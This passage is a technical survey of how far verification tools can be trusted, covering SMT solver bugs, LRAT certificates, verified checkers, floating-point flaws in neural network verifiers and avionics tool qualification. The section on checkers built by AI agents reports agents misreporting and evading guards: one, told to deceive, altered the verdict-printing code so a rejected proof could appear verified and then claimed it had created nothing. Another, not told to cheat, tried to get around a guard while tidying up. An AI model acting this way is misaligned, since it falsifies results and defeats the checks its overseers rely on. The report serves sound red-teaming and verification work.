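If j comes before i, the invariant rules out the third statement. If j equals i, the definition of the new bound rules it out. So the query is unsatisfiable, and the invariant still holds. The real query is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds its axioms for lists and other standard constructs.

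*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that Dafny works in much the same way. Solvers often fail to find a proof that exists, and renaming a variable can make a successful proof time out. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that this delayed deployments of a verified authorisation system. These failures don't affect soundness, but a wrong "unsat" is a false proof, and Verus or Dafny would report the program as verified. Shah and colleagues counted 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, whereas HOL Light's kernel had about 400.

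### A decade of bug hunts

By October 2019, users had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 over more than three years, and fewer than 50 in CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, over more than eight. They found nearly all of them during ordinary use. That makes these bugs more worrying than most flaws in proof assistants, which honest users seldom trigger.

Researchers then turned to fuzzing, where the main difficulty is knowing when an answer is wrong. The tool YinYang fuses two formulas so that the right answer is known in advance, and it found 30 soundness bugs in the two solvers. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) reports 29 critical bugs in seven solvers.

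The largest campaign used OpFuzz, a program of only 212 lines. It takes an existing formula, swaps one operator for another of the same type (such as "greater than" for "equals"), and gives the result to two solvers. If one returns "sat" and the other "unsat", one of them is wrong. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes a year of testing that led to 1,092 bug reports for Z3 and CVC4. Developers confirmed 819 of the bugs, including 184 soundness bugs, 157 of which were in Z3.

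One of their formulas requires a real number a such that 2a/a = a/a = 1. No nonzero number works, but the solvers' shared input language lets division by zero have any value, so a = 0 with 0/0 = 1 is a solution. Z3 made the dangerous kind of mistake by answering "unsat".

Later campaigns used language models to keep up with new solver features. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used a model to turn the solvers' documentation into programs that generate test formulas. They reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5. Most were crashes and only four were soundness bugs, but three of the Z3 bugs had been in the solver for more than six years. The latest figures are from *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026), which reports 19 confirmed new bugs in cvc5 and 18 in Z3 from a six-month campaign. Maltsis and Winterer don't say how many affected soundness. In the one soundness bug they describe,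 Z3 reported a solution to a formula that has none, so a verifier would only have missed a proof.

The fall from 184 soundness bugs to four may mean that the solvers have improved, but the campaigns differed in length and method. Donaldson points out that a bug count depends as much on how thoroughly earlier campaigns have removed a program's bugs as on the quality of the new test. Dangerous faults remain. In November 2026 Z3, with its default settings, still answered "unsat" when asked whether a set B could contain 0, lie within {0, 1, 2, 3}, and have a union with itself of size 4, although the set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions.

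### A certificate for four clauses

The de Bruijn criterion can also be applied to solvers that write a certificate with each "unsat" answer for a much simpler program to check. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, the most widely checked certificate format for SAT.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates it with four clauses:

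1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each of the four combinations of values violates one clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. With x written as 1, y as 2, and 0 marking the end of a list, the LRAT proof has two lines:

`5 1 0 1 2 0`
`6 0 5 3 4 0`

The first line adds a fifth clause, which is just "x". The numbers after the first zero are hints, which name the clauses that justify the step, here 1 and 2. The checker proceeds as follows:

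- It supposes that the new clause is false, so x is false.
- It looks up clause 1, "x or y". Since x is false, y must be true.
- It looks up clause 2, "x or not y". Both parts are now false, which is a contradiction. So x must be true, and the checker adds clause 5.

The second line adds an empty clause, with hints 5, 3 and 4. An empty clause can never be true, so deriving it shows that the formula has no solution.

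- There is nothing to suppose this time.
- Clause 5 makes x true.
- Clause 3, "not x or y", then makes y true.
- Clause 4, "not x or not y", is false, and the proof is complete.

At each hint except the last, the checker only has to confirm that all but one part of the named clause is false, and then set the remaining part to true. At the last hint, every part must be false. Suppose a faulty solver gave the hints 1 and 3 for the first step. After clause 1, the checker has x false and y true. This makes clause 3 true when it should be false, so the checker rejects the proof without looking for a clause that would have worked.

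In the older DRAT format, the same proof contains only the two new clauses, "x" and the empty clause. A DRAT checker has to find the clauses that force a value, and a single step may involve thousands of them. Doing this at a tolerable speed takes elaborate data structures, which programmers can get wrong. An LRAT checker needs little more than a table of clauses and a loop, so people can realistically prove it correct.

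The proof of correctness is short in outline. If the original formula has a solution, neither adding a clause that follows from the others nor deleting a clause can remove that solution, so the empty clause can never appear.

Both formats also allow a step called RAT, which can add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, as long as a satisfiable formula remains satisfiable. For example, if a formula contains "x or y" and no clause contains "not x", we may add "x". This excludes the solution where only y is true, but we can always change x to true without violating any clause. Solvers use such steps to discard symmetrical cases. LRAT hints for these steps list every clause that contains the negated variable and how to handle it.

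### Verified checkers for SAT

In 2016 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that solvers would need too much time and memory to write LRAT directly. In their method, the solver writes DRAT, an unverified program such as drat-trim finds the hints and writes LRAT, and a verified checker checks the result. Nobody has to trust drat-trim, because a wrong hint only makes the final check fail. The SAT solver CaDiCaL can now write LRAT itself. *Happy Ending* (2024), a paper on the empty hexagon problem in geometry, describes sending these proofs straight to a verified checker while the solver runs, with little loss of speed.

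Several verified checkers exist, and their proofs reach different depths.

| Checker | Where its proof was done | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| cake_lpr | HOL4 | The machine code, through the verified CakeML compiler |
| lrat_isa | Isabelle | An intermediate language that a compiler still has to translate |
| Lean's own LRAT checker | Lean | The Lean program, but not Lean's compiler or runtime |

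A checker usually reports its verdict as a line of text, which a proof assistant cannot use as a theorem. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, turns the verdict into a theorem by running Lean's checker inside Lean. The theorem then depends on compiled code, as did the few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. To prevent a similar mismatch between code and definition in the program that reads the solver's output, Szeider gave that program no definition in the logic, so its compiled code has none to contradict. Szeider also proved that the checker is sound for any input.

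The translation of the original problem into clauses can also be wrong, so Szeider recommends writing the translation in Lean and proving it correct.

### Why SMT answers are harder to certify

An SMT solver contains a SAT solver, which treats each statement such as x > 0 as a true-or-false variable. Other modules supply facts about numbers and data as extra clauses. A certificate has to justify more than the SAT reasoning:

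- **Preprocessing.** Solvers simplify a query before they start. A rule that replaced 2a/a with 2 would be wrong when a is 0.
- **Theory lemmas.** "Not x > 0, or not x < 0" is true of numbers but doesn't follow from the other clauses. The certificate has to show why it is true.
- **Quantifiers.** When a query has a statement about every j, the certificate has to record which values the solver put in place of j.
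- **Translation.** The query must mean what the verifier intended, or a correct "unsat" proves the wrong thing.

Hints can help with theory lemmas too. Suppose the solver uses the lemma that x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2 can't all hold. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts the first. The certificate needs only a multiplier for each inequality, here 1 for all three, and the checker does the addition.

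RAT steps, on the other hand, become unsound. For example, a formula with the single clause x < 0 has solutions. No clause contains "not x > 0", so RAT allows us to add x > 0. With the lemma that x can't be both positive and negative, the empty clause follows.

Shah and colleagues report that program verifiers do not check solver proofs. Z3's proofs leave out detail and don't cover all its features. cvc5 can write proofs in several formats, and separate checkers exist for them. Shah and colleagues' new solver, Sundance, has only 13,612 lines of code and writes a proof with every "unsat" answer. Its proof format cannot record preprocessing, but Sundance keeps this gap small by doing very little preprocessing. However, its proof checker can pass theory lemmas to other SMT solvers, and the user must then trust those solvers. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an SMT solver that a coding agent wrote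 from scratch. Producing checkable proofs was the hardest part, and it still fails on some problems.

Philipp found that Sundance could also produce a valid proof for the wrong query. An SMT query can make temporary assumptions and later withdraw them. Philipp's test assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption, then assumed x = 2 and asked for a solution. Sundance kept the first assumption and answered "unsat", since x can't be both 1 and 2. A verified checker accepted the proof, which correctly refuted the clauses in the certificate, but those clauses did not represent the query. An SMT checker therefore has to read the original query itself and confirm that each assumption in the proof is still in force when the query asks for a solution.

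### Checkers written by AI agents

Tobias Philipp works at the German security company secunet. In Philipp's system, described in November 2026, AI agents wrote every proof and every line of code for a set of verified checkers. Most of the agents used the model Claude Opus 5.5. No human reviewed their code or proofs. The work on each kind of certificate went roughly like this:

1. The agents wrote a specification in Isabelle/HOL of what acceptance must guarantee, and a checker with a proof that it meets the specification.
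2. Philipp and separate reviewing agents examined the specification. It was then frozen, and a program blocked the agents who worked from it from changing it.
3. Other agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.

The agents also modified Z3 to write certificates. When Z3 can't justify a step, it marks the step as a hole, and the check fails if the proof depends on that hole. A query normally counts as certified only if both checkers accept it. Queries about bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits) go through a separate chain with just one checker.

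Verus relies on Z3, so Z3 had helped to verify the programs meant to check it. Philipp therefore collected all the answers Z3 gave during that verification and ran the checkers on them. This would be circular with only the Rust checkers, but the Isabelle checkers do not depend on Verus or Z3.

All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed. Another program also confirmed that the last stage of Verus's translation had produced the right query in each case. This result is weak evidence about other people's code, as Philipp acknowledges. Of the queries, 3,533 came from the three checkers themselves. The other 193 came from examples in Philipp's earlier tutorial and small programs that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features before designing the certificate format.

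The review of the translation check showed that an agent's own tests can be misleading. The agents' validator reported complete success in every round, but four of six independent reviews found faults in the specification or the programs around it. In the fourth review, a reviewer built a query with an oddly written symbol that two programs read differently, and the system certified a false result.

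### Does it trust nothing by default?

Philipp says the system trusts no component by default, and publishes a "trust manifest" of what users must trust anyway. The list is long.

| Still trusted | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Specifications and their Verus copies, about 5,100 lines | Review by Philipp and by AI agents |
| Parsers and driver code, about 7,300 lines | Tests, and in most cases a second parser to compare with |
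| Code that prints the verdict, about 1,150 lines | Tests, and a block on changes |
| Tools that enforce the rules on agents, about 1,360 lines | Tests and staged attacks |
| The front end of Verus, which turns Rust into logic | Indirect tests |
| Isabelle, the compilers and Verus's standard library | Mostly outside the project, though it rechecked most of the library's proofs |

The slogan is therefore false if taken literally. The system does make explicit what must be trusted, and for certified queries this is much less code than the half a million lines of Z3. That is a real gain, but some entries on the list are more worrying than others.

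The front end of Verus is the most serious remaining weakness. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version used that let Verus accept a false theorem. Z3 answers the resulting query correctly, so certification doesn't reveal the error. The checkers themselves have some protection because their Isabelle versions don't go through Verus, but a programmer who verifies an ordinary Rust program has no such alternative. In addition, 87 proof obligations in Verus's standard library still depend on unchecked answers from Z3.

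Philipp also attacked the system by planting faults. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The tools that police the agents had six gaps, and Philipp has since blocked the attacks that revealed them. In one attack, an agent that had been told to deceive changed the code that prints the verdict so that a rejected proof could appear as verified, then reported that it had created nothing. Another agent, which had not been told to cheat, tried to get around a guard while tidying up. The policing tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could disable them.

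Models from one family wrote nearly everything and did much of the reviewing, so they may miss the same errors. Different kernels and solvers checked the two sets of proofs, which reduces this risk for the proofs but not for the specifications or the parsers.

### Faults in the tools that others trust

Comparing the new checkers with existing tools exposed soundness defects in three unverified proof checkers:

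- lrat-check, which comes with drat-trim, accepts an empty clause with no hints. It therefore "verifies" that "x or y" and "not x or y" have no solution.
- lrat-trim accepts a proof that misuses a clause of the form "x or not x" as a hint.
- drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it takes −010 to mean −8. Given the clauses "variable 8" and "not variable 10", it sees a contradiction.

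These faults are harmless to someone who uses drat-trim only to produce LRAT proofs for a verified checker, but they matter to anyone who treats drat-trim's own result as final, as people have for years.

Philipp also found defects in five solvers: Z3, Sundance, clasp, Boolector and Bitwuzla. Clasp handles answer-set programs, a kind of logic program used for planning and configuration. It reported that a program with two answers had none, and it reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. Boolector and Bitwuzla misread definitions that reuse a name, which a newer version of Bitwuzla already fixes. Within three days of Philipp's reports, the developers had fixed both defects in clasp and two of the three in Z3. The drat-trim report had received no answer.

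### What checking costs

Checking a SAT solver's answer can be fast. Philipp's Rust checker is about as fast as the unverified lrat-trim on one processor thread, and with eight threads it takes 38% of lrat-trim's time. It is also about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, although cake_lpr has the stronger guarantee because its proof extends to machine code. In Szeider's test, turning a certificate into a Lean theorem took about 15 times as much processor time as running lrat_isa.

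Certifying and validating all 3,726 SMT queries took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had needed to verify the code. But the ratio varied widely between checkers. One took seven times as long to certify as to verify, and another took little more than half as long. Philipp measured these times on a busy laptop.

Solvers also slow down when they have to write proofs. Shah and colleagues found that, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, Z3 solved 99.8% of a set of Verus queries without proofs and 97.7% with them. On Dafny queries, the rate fell from 98.0% to 66.5%. The rates without proofs are inflated because Z3 had already solved all these queries for the original developers, but a Dafny user who required Z3's proofs would still lose about a third of the results.

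Large SAT proofs are hard to store. The certificates for the empty-hexagon problem come to 174 terabytes. Szeider checked them as a stream while the solver ran. The memory needed for this depends on the clauses still in use, not on the length of the proof. He saved none of the certificates, so a sceptic who wants to recheck them has to run the solver again.

Checkers also can't certify every correct answer. Philipp's SMT checkers don't support queries about strings or arrays, and the floating-point chain supports only one rounding mode. For answer-set programs, clingo, the system built around clasp, wrote no proof in 322 of 16,015 runs because the format didn't cover the chosen options, and another 31 runs gave no valid proof. Without a certificate, a team may rely on the solver's "unsat" answer alone, so a project should say which of its results have certificates.

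## Neural network verifiers: proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Even if a user can check a solver's certificate, a correct answer may not apply to the program that runs. Neural network verifiers are an unusually clear case, because most of them prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results.

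### What the tools claim to prove

A network that classifies images takes the brightness of each pixel, computes a score for each possible label and chooses the highest-scoring one. Changes too small for people to notice can make it choose a wrong label, and attackers can search for such changes. A verifier tries to prove that no small change to a given image has this effect.

Let x₀ be the image, y its correct label, fᵢ(x) the score for label i on an image x, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. The property, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) define it in *SoundnessBench*, is then:

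Robust(x₀) means that f_y(x) − fᵢ(x) > 0 for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel and every label i other than y.

Each proof covers one image and its close neighbours. It doesn't show that the network will label other images correctly.

The tools can also verify networks used for control. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 186 problems about small networks that advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first worked on these problems, the tools took from a few seconds to several days on each, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties set for an image network with 138 million parameters.

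### A network with two neurons

Most networks repeat two steps. They multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the products, then apply a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Take a network with one input x, which may vary between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)

Suppose there are only two labels, and the correct one leads by m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. The verifier has to prove that m is always positive. It could proceed in three ways:

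1. It can bound each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so m is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This isn't enough, because the method ignores the fact that the two neurons can't both be 1.
2. It can bound each neuron by a straight line. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these, x cancels out and the sum is at most 1. So m is at least 0.5, which proves the property.
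3. It can split the problem into cases. If x is 0 or more, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ = x, so m is at least 0.5. If x is negative, the same argument works with the neurons swapped.

In a large network the straight lines are often too loose, so the best tools combine the second and third methods. They compute bounds, split any case the bounds don't settle, and repeat, which is known as branch and bound. Each split can double the number of cases, and for common networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Running out of time leaves a property unproved but doesn't make the tool unsound.

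### When adding 1 changes nothing

Computers normally store fractions and large numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. The double-precision format has 53 binary digits, so above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) neighbouring numbers are at least 2 apart. There is no double-precision number for 10¹⁶ + 1, and the computer rounds it to 10¹⁶. As a result:

| Calculation | Real numbers | Double precision |
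|---|---|---|
| (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ | 1 | 0 |
| (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

The order of the operations can therefore change the result, which never happens over the real numbers. The result also depends on the precision. Machine-learning libraries typically use 32-bit numbers, which have only 24 binary digits of precision, and some specialised chips use 16 or even 8 bits, as Manino, Farias and colleagues point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

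A single neuron may add thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many images the computer handles at once, and it can change from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore treat the deployed network as a different mathematical object, which may have several possible outputs for one image. To verify it, a tool would have to prove the property for every storable input near x₀ and every output the deployment could produce. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed one.

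### Correct proofs about the wrong network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that neglecting rounding leads to false claims of robustness. They searched efficiently for images that refuted a verifier's claims about an already trained network. They also built networks that made a second verifier give wrong results. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors inside the verifiers themselves. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only on verifiers that rely on numerical optimisation software, and a verifier could avoid it by computing its bounds more carefully.

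Szász and colleagues tested whether careful bounds are enough. They altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depends on how the computer carries out the arithmetic. It labels 98.11% of test images correctly under some conditions and 0.11% under others. They ran the altered networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images. For one network, going from one image to ten switched the behaviour in three of the four combinations of library and processor.

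They then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, using 100 images. A configuration passed if it certified none of them.

| What the behaviour depends on | Where the network misbehaved | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
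| Order of additions, hardest version | None of the 8 | 10 of 10 |

The four configurations that passed the harder test were probably lucky that their bounds were wide enough to include the bad output. The last row is weaker evidence than the first, because nobody observed that network producing a bad output. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still have detected the problem, since users can rarely list every order of operations that a complicated system might use. That is reasonable if the verifier is claimed to cover any deployment, but missing the problem doesn't violate a guarantee that covers only real numbers.

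These attacks require somebody to tamper with the network, so they matter most to people who verify a network they got from someone else. Honest developers also face some risk, because Jia and Rinard's search worked on a network that nobody had built to deceive, and Szász and colleagues cite later research in which reordering the additions alone produced wrong labels. A network whose correct label leads by a wide margin, as in the two-neuron example, is at less risk from ordinary rounding. But the size of the rounding error depends on the weights, so no single margin is safe for every network.

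### Hidden counterexamples

Verifiers also contain programming errors, which are hard to notice because usually nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, a type of image network, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later traced the result to a fault in how Marabou used an outside solver.

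Zhou and colleagues created SoundnessBench to catch such errors. They trained 26 small networks on random data and planted up to ten counterexamples in each. They trained each network to give a wrong label at the planted points but correct labels everywhere near them. Verifiers usually start with a quick search for counterexamples and attempt a proof only if they find none, so the planted ones had to escape that search. Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger searches and kept the 206 counterexamples that these missed. They also included ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume every proof was wrong.

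Any proof for one of the 206 problems is false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, one of them in two versions:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10, or 7 with another way of splitting cases | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10, or 4 with another way of splitting cases | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with the tanh function, two vision transformers |
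| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None, but it doesn't support vision transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | None, but it doesn't support vision transformers |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they used the same library to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across the image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when that wasn't so. Its developers fixed the fault after seeing the test cases. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed it, just as comparing Lean's official kernel with Lean4lean would not have revealed the Collatz fault. Marabou's developers suspected a problem with the commercial optimiser Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

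Some of the people who created SoundnessBench also develop α,β-CROWN, so they published evidence against their own tool. But the benchmark can't show that a verifier is sound. PyRAT reported no false proofs, but for several kinds of network it proved only a minority of the ordinary problems, so it had few chances to report a false proof.

### How the competition settles conflicts

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers don't know most of the answers in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the second must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. If the output violates the property, they count the proof as wrong.

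Rounding makes counterexamples harder to judge. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another refuted a slightly stricter one. Since 2026 the input has to stay exactly within the limits. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which uses floating point. A proof that is correct for real numbers could therefore be marked wrong because of a violation that exists only after rounding. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases depend on such details and describe the rule as a compromise.

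The rule also can't expose a false proof unless some tool finds a counterexample. The vision-transformer problems from 2023 were still in use in 2026, and their designers had already removed images on which a standard attack succeeds. The tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's answers may well be right, but it would have received the same points for false proofs that nobody refuted. Marabou's result in 2023 looked just as good at first. Another tool, SobolBox, tests sample points and reports a proof if it finds no violation near them. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox received credit for 204 of them.

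The penalties also need careful interpretation, because they cover both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. The tool Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with no penalties. This is a good sign, but it means only that no other tool refuted its answers.

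SoundnessBench is now part of the competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that all its problems had counterexamples in 2025. A developer who knew this could have avoided penalties by never reporting a proof. The 2026 set has 60 problems and includes some true properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them, although earlier tools had missed most of the planted counterexamples. As searches improve, the benchmark tests the proving part of a tool less often. The organisers plan to look into using known answers for scoring, which would expose false proofs even when no tool finds a counterexample.

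### Rounding outwards

A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For 10¹⁶ + 1, this gives a range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ + 2. Subtracting 10¹⁶ leaves a range from 0 to 2, which contains both the real answer, 1, and the computer's answer, 0. But if the verifier subtracts first and then adds 1, its range contains only 1. A deployed network that adds first would still compute 0, which is outside that range.

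Szász and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Outward rounding always covers the real-number answer. It is also guaranteed to cover the deployed network's answer if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployment, but not otherwise. Adding the numbers in order of size doesn't solve the problem, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

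The practical solution would be to fix the order of operations in the deployed system and verify that order. According to *TAO* (2025), the order varies because software merges operations and schedules them differently from run to run, and systems that remove this variation run more slowly and take considerable engineering effort. Developers could also switch to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of one small unit. Szász and colleagues regard this as promising because it keeps the rounding error within a known limit.

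### Verifying the code itself

Engineers could instead write the network as a C program and give it to a general software verifier, which reasons about floating-point operations exactly as the program performs them and so can find faults that don't exist over the real numbers. For example, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases over the real numbers as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for an x that is about 0.000003 larger, because the computer rounds the denominator up.

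Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 such programs with known correct answers, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest, so more than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code of the mathematical functions that the programs call made little difference.

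These tools have improved over the years, and an earlier version of the benchmark led to large gains between 2023 and 2024. But for now, users must choose between tools that handle large networks over the real numbers and tools that model the arithmetic the networks actually use but handle very little.

### Certificates from Marabou

When Marabou reports a proof, it can also write a certificate. This is a tree in which each branching point splits the problem into cases, and each leaf must contain a proof that its case has no counterexample. The tree for the two-neuron network has two leaves. When x ≥ 0, a counterexample would need 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0, with h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and x ≤ 1. Adding these gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible.

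As in the SMT certificates for inequalities, Marabou stores a multiplier for each condition, and the checker adds the multiplied conditions together. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever no numbers satisfy all the linear conditions.

The original checker was a C++ program that used floating point, so its own arithmetic could be wrong. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a system for programming and proving theorems. The replacement uses exact numbers of any length, which removes rounding but makes the checker slower. It accepts a proof only if every node in the tree passes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds a formal proof that the core of the checker uses Farkas' lemma correctly. Users must still trust Imandra, the code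 around the core and the compiler.

A checker of this kind would protect against rounding errors in an optimiser, since no valid certificate exists for a false statement about the real-number network. The user also needs to know that the conditions in the certificate describe the right network. If a tool encodes a pooling layer incorrectly in those conditions, the certificate can be valid for a different network, much as Sundance's proof was valid for the wrong query. Few verifiers produce certificates so far, and the organisers of VNN-COMP say that requiring them is a longer-term goal.

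Checking a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee that its conclusion holds for the deployed network, which runs in floating point. The Imandra checker would correctly confirm that (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 1, even if the deployed network computes 0.

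## Kind 2: qualifying a model checker for aircraft software

A company that uses formal proofs to verify civil aircraft software has to persuade a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that the risk of a false proof is acceptable. Both agencies accept the same published documents as a way to show that software is fit to fly, and these documents state when a company may rely on a tool's output. NASA funded a study that applied them to Kind 2, an open-source model checker. A model checker tries to prove automatically that a property holds in every state a system can reach.

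### What the aviation rules ask

The central document, DO-178C, assigns software a level from A to E according to the harm a failure could do. A failure could be catastrophic at Level A, would annoy the crew at Level D, and would have no effect at Level E (Cofer 2015, *Are You Qualified For This Position?*). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, which specify what a company must achieve but not how. One objective is that the detailed "low-level" requirements from which programmers write the code must comply with the high-level requirements.

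Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues (2017), in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, explain that a tool needs qualification when two conditions hold:

- The tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C asks for.
- Nobody verifies the tool's output.

A team may therefore use an unqualified model checker to look for bugs, or to generate tests that engineers then review. It needs a qualified one if a result of "proved" will replace the engineers' own check. Qualification applies only to one project, so a company has to qualify the tool again to use it on another system.

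DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool. DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, separately requires the method itself to be sound. According to Cofer, companies typically meet this requirement with peer-reviewed academic papers. He stresses that it doesn't cover the soundness of the tool, which falls under tool qualification. Chow likewise distinguished doubting some axioms from doubting the program that applies them. A company therefore needs a published argument that the method is sound, and it needs mostly tests to qualify the program.

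### How much evidence a tool needs

DO-178C sorts tools by what could go wrong if they fail:

- **Criterion 1.** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is an example.
- **Criterion 2.** The tool automates a check and could miss an error. The company also uses the result to justify dropping or reducing other checks, or development steps that could affect the software.
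- **Criterion 3.** The tool could miss an error, but the company uses the result only for the check that the tool automates.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
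| 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an analysis tool proves that some Level A code never divides by zero. If the company uses the proof only to show that the source code is accurate and consistent, Criterion 3 applies and the tool needs TQL-5. If the company also skips tests of how the compiled program handles division by zero, Criterion 2 applies and the tool needs TQL-4. For Level C code, TQL-5 would be enough in both cases. A program that generated the Level A code would need TQL-1.

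A faulty code generator can put an error into a correct program, whereas a faulty analysis tool does harm only if the programmers have already made an error, which a review or a test may still find. Dropping some tests removes part of this protection, so the rules require more evidence about the tool.

TQL-4 requires much more paperwork than TQL-5. TQL-5 has 14 objectives, all concerning the company that uses the tool. The company has to state what it needs the tool to do, install the tool and test it. TQL-4 has 38 objectives, and 20 of the 24 additional ones concern how the developers built the tool, including their plans, requirements and design. University groups that develop tools often have no documents covering these.

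At TQL-1, developers have to test a tool essentially as they would flight software. AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016) describes a generator with about 50,000 handwritten lines of code and as many generated ones, and suggests a rough figure of $50 per line. At that rate, the handwritten part alone would cost $2.5 million.

*Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Airbus replaced unit tests, which run small pieces of code separately, with proofs for safety-critical software, starting with the A400M, A380 and A350. In *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, Lawford cites skipping unit tests after such a proof as an example of Criterion 2.

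### Proving that exactly one mode is active

The NASA study used a flight guidance system, which switches between modes such as holding a heading and following a navigation signal. One of its requirements is that exactly one mode is active.

A much simpler controller with two modes, "roll" and "heading", is enough to show how Kind 2 proves this. Its memory records which modes are active now and which ones it has scheduled for the next step. At each step it does two things:

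- It makes the scheduled modes active and all others inactive.
- It schedules exactly one mode for the next step, depending on whether the pilot is pressing the heading button.

At the start, roll is the only active mode and the only scheduled one.

Let P be the property "exactly one mode is active". The ordinary induction that worked for the traffic light fails to prove P. If only roll is active but both modes are scheduled, P holds, yet both modes become active at the next step. The controller can never reach such a state, but the induction step has to cover every state in which P holds.

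Kind 2 can use a stronger form called k-induction, which takes more of the system's history into account. Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, define a property as k-inductive if it passes two tests:

1. **Base case.** The property holds in the first k states of every run.
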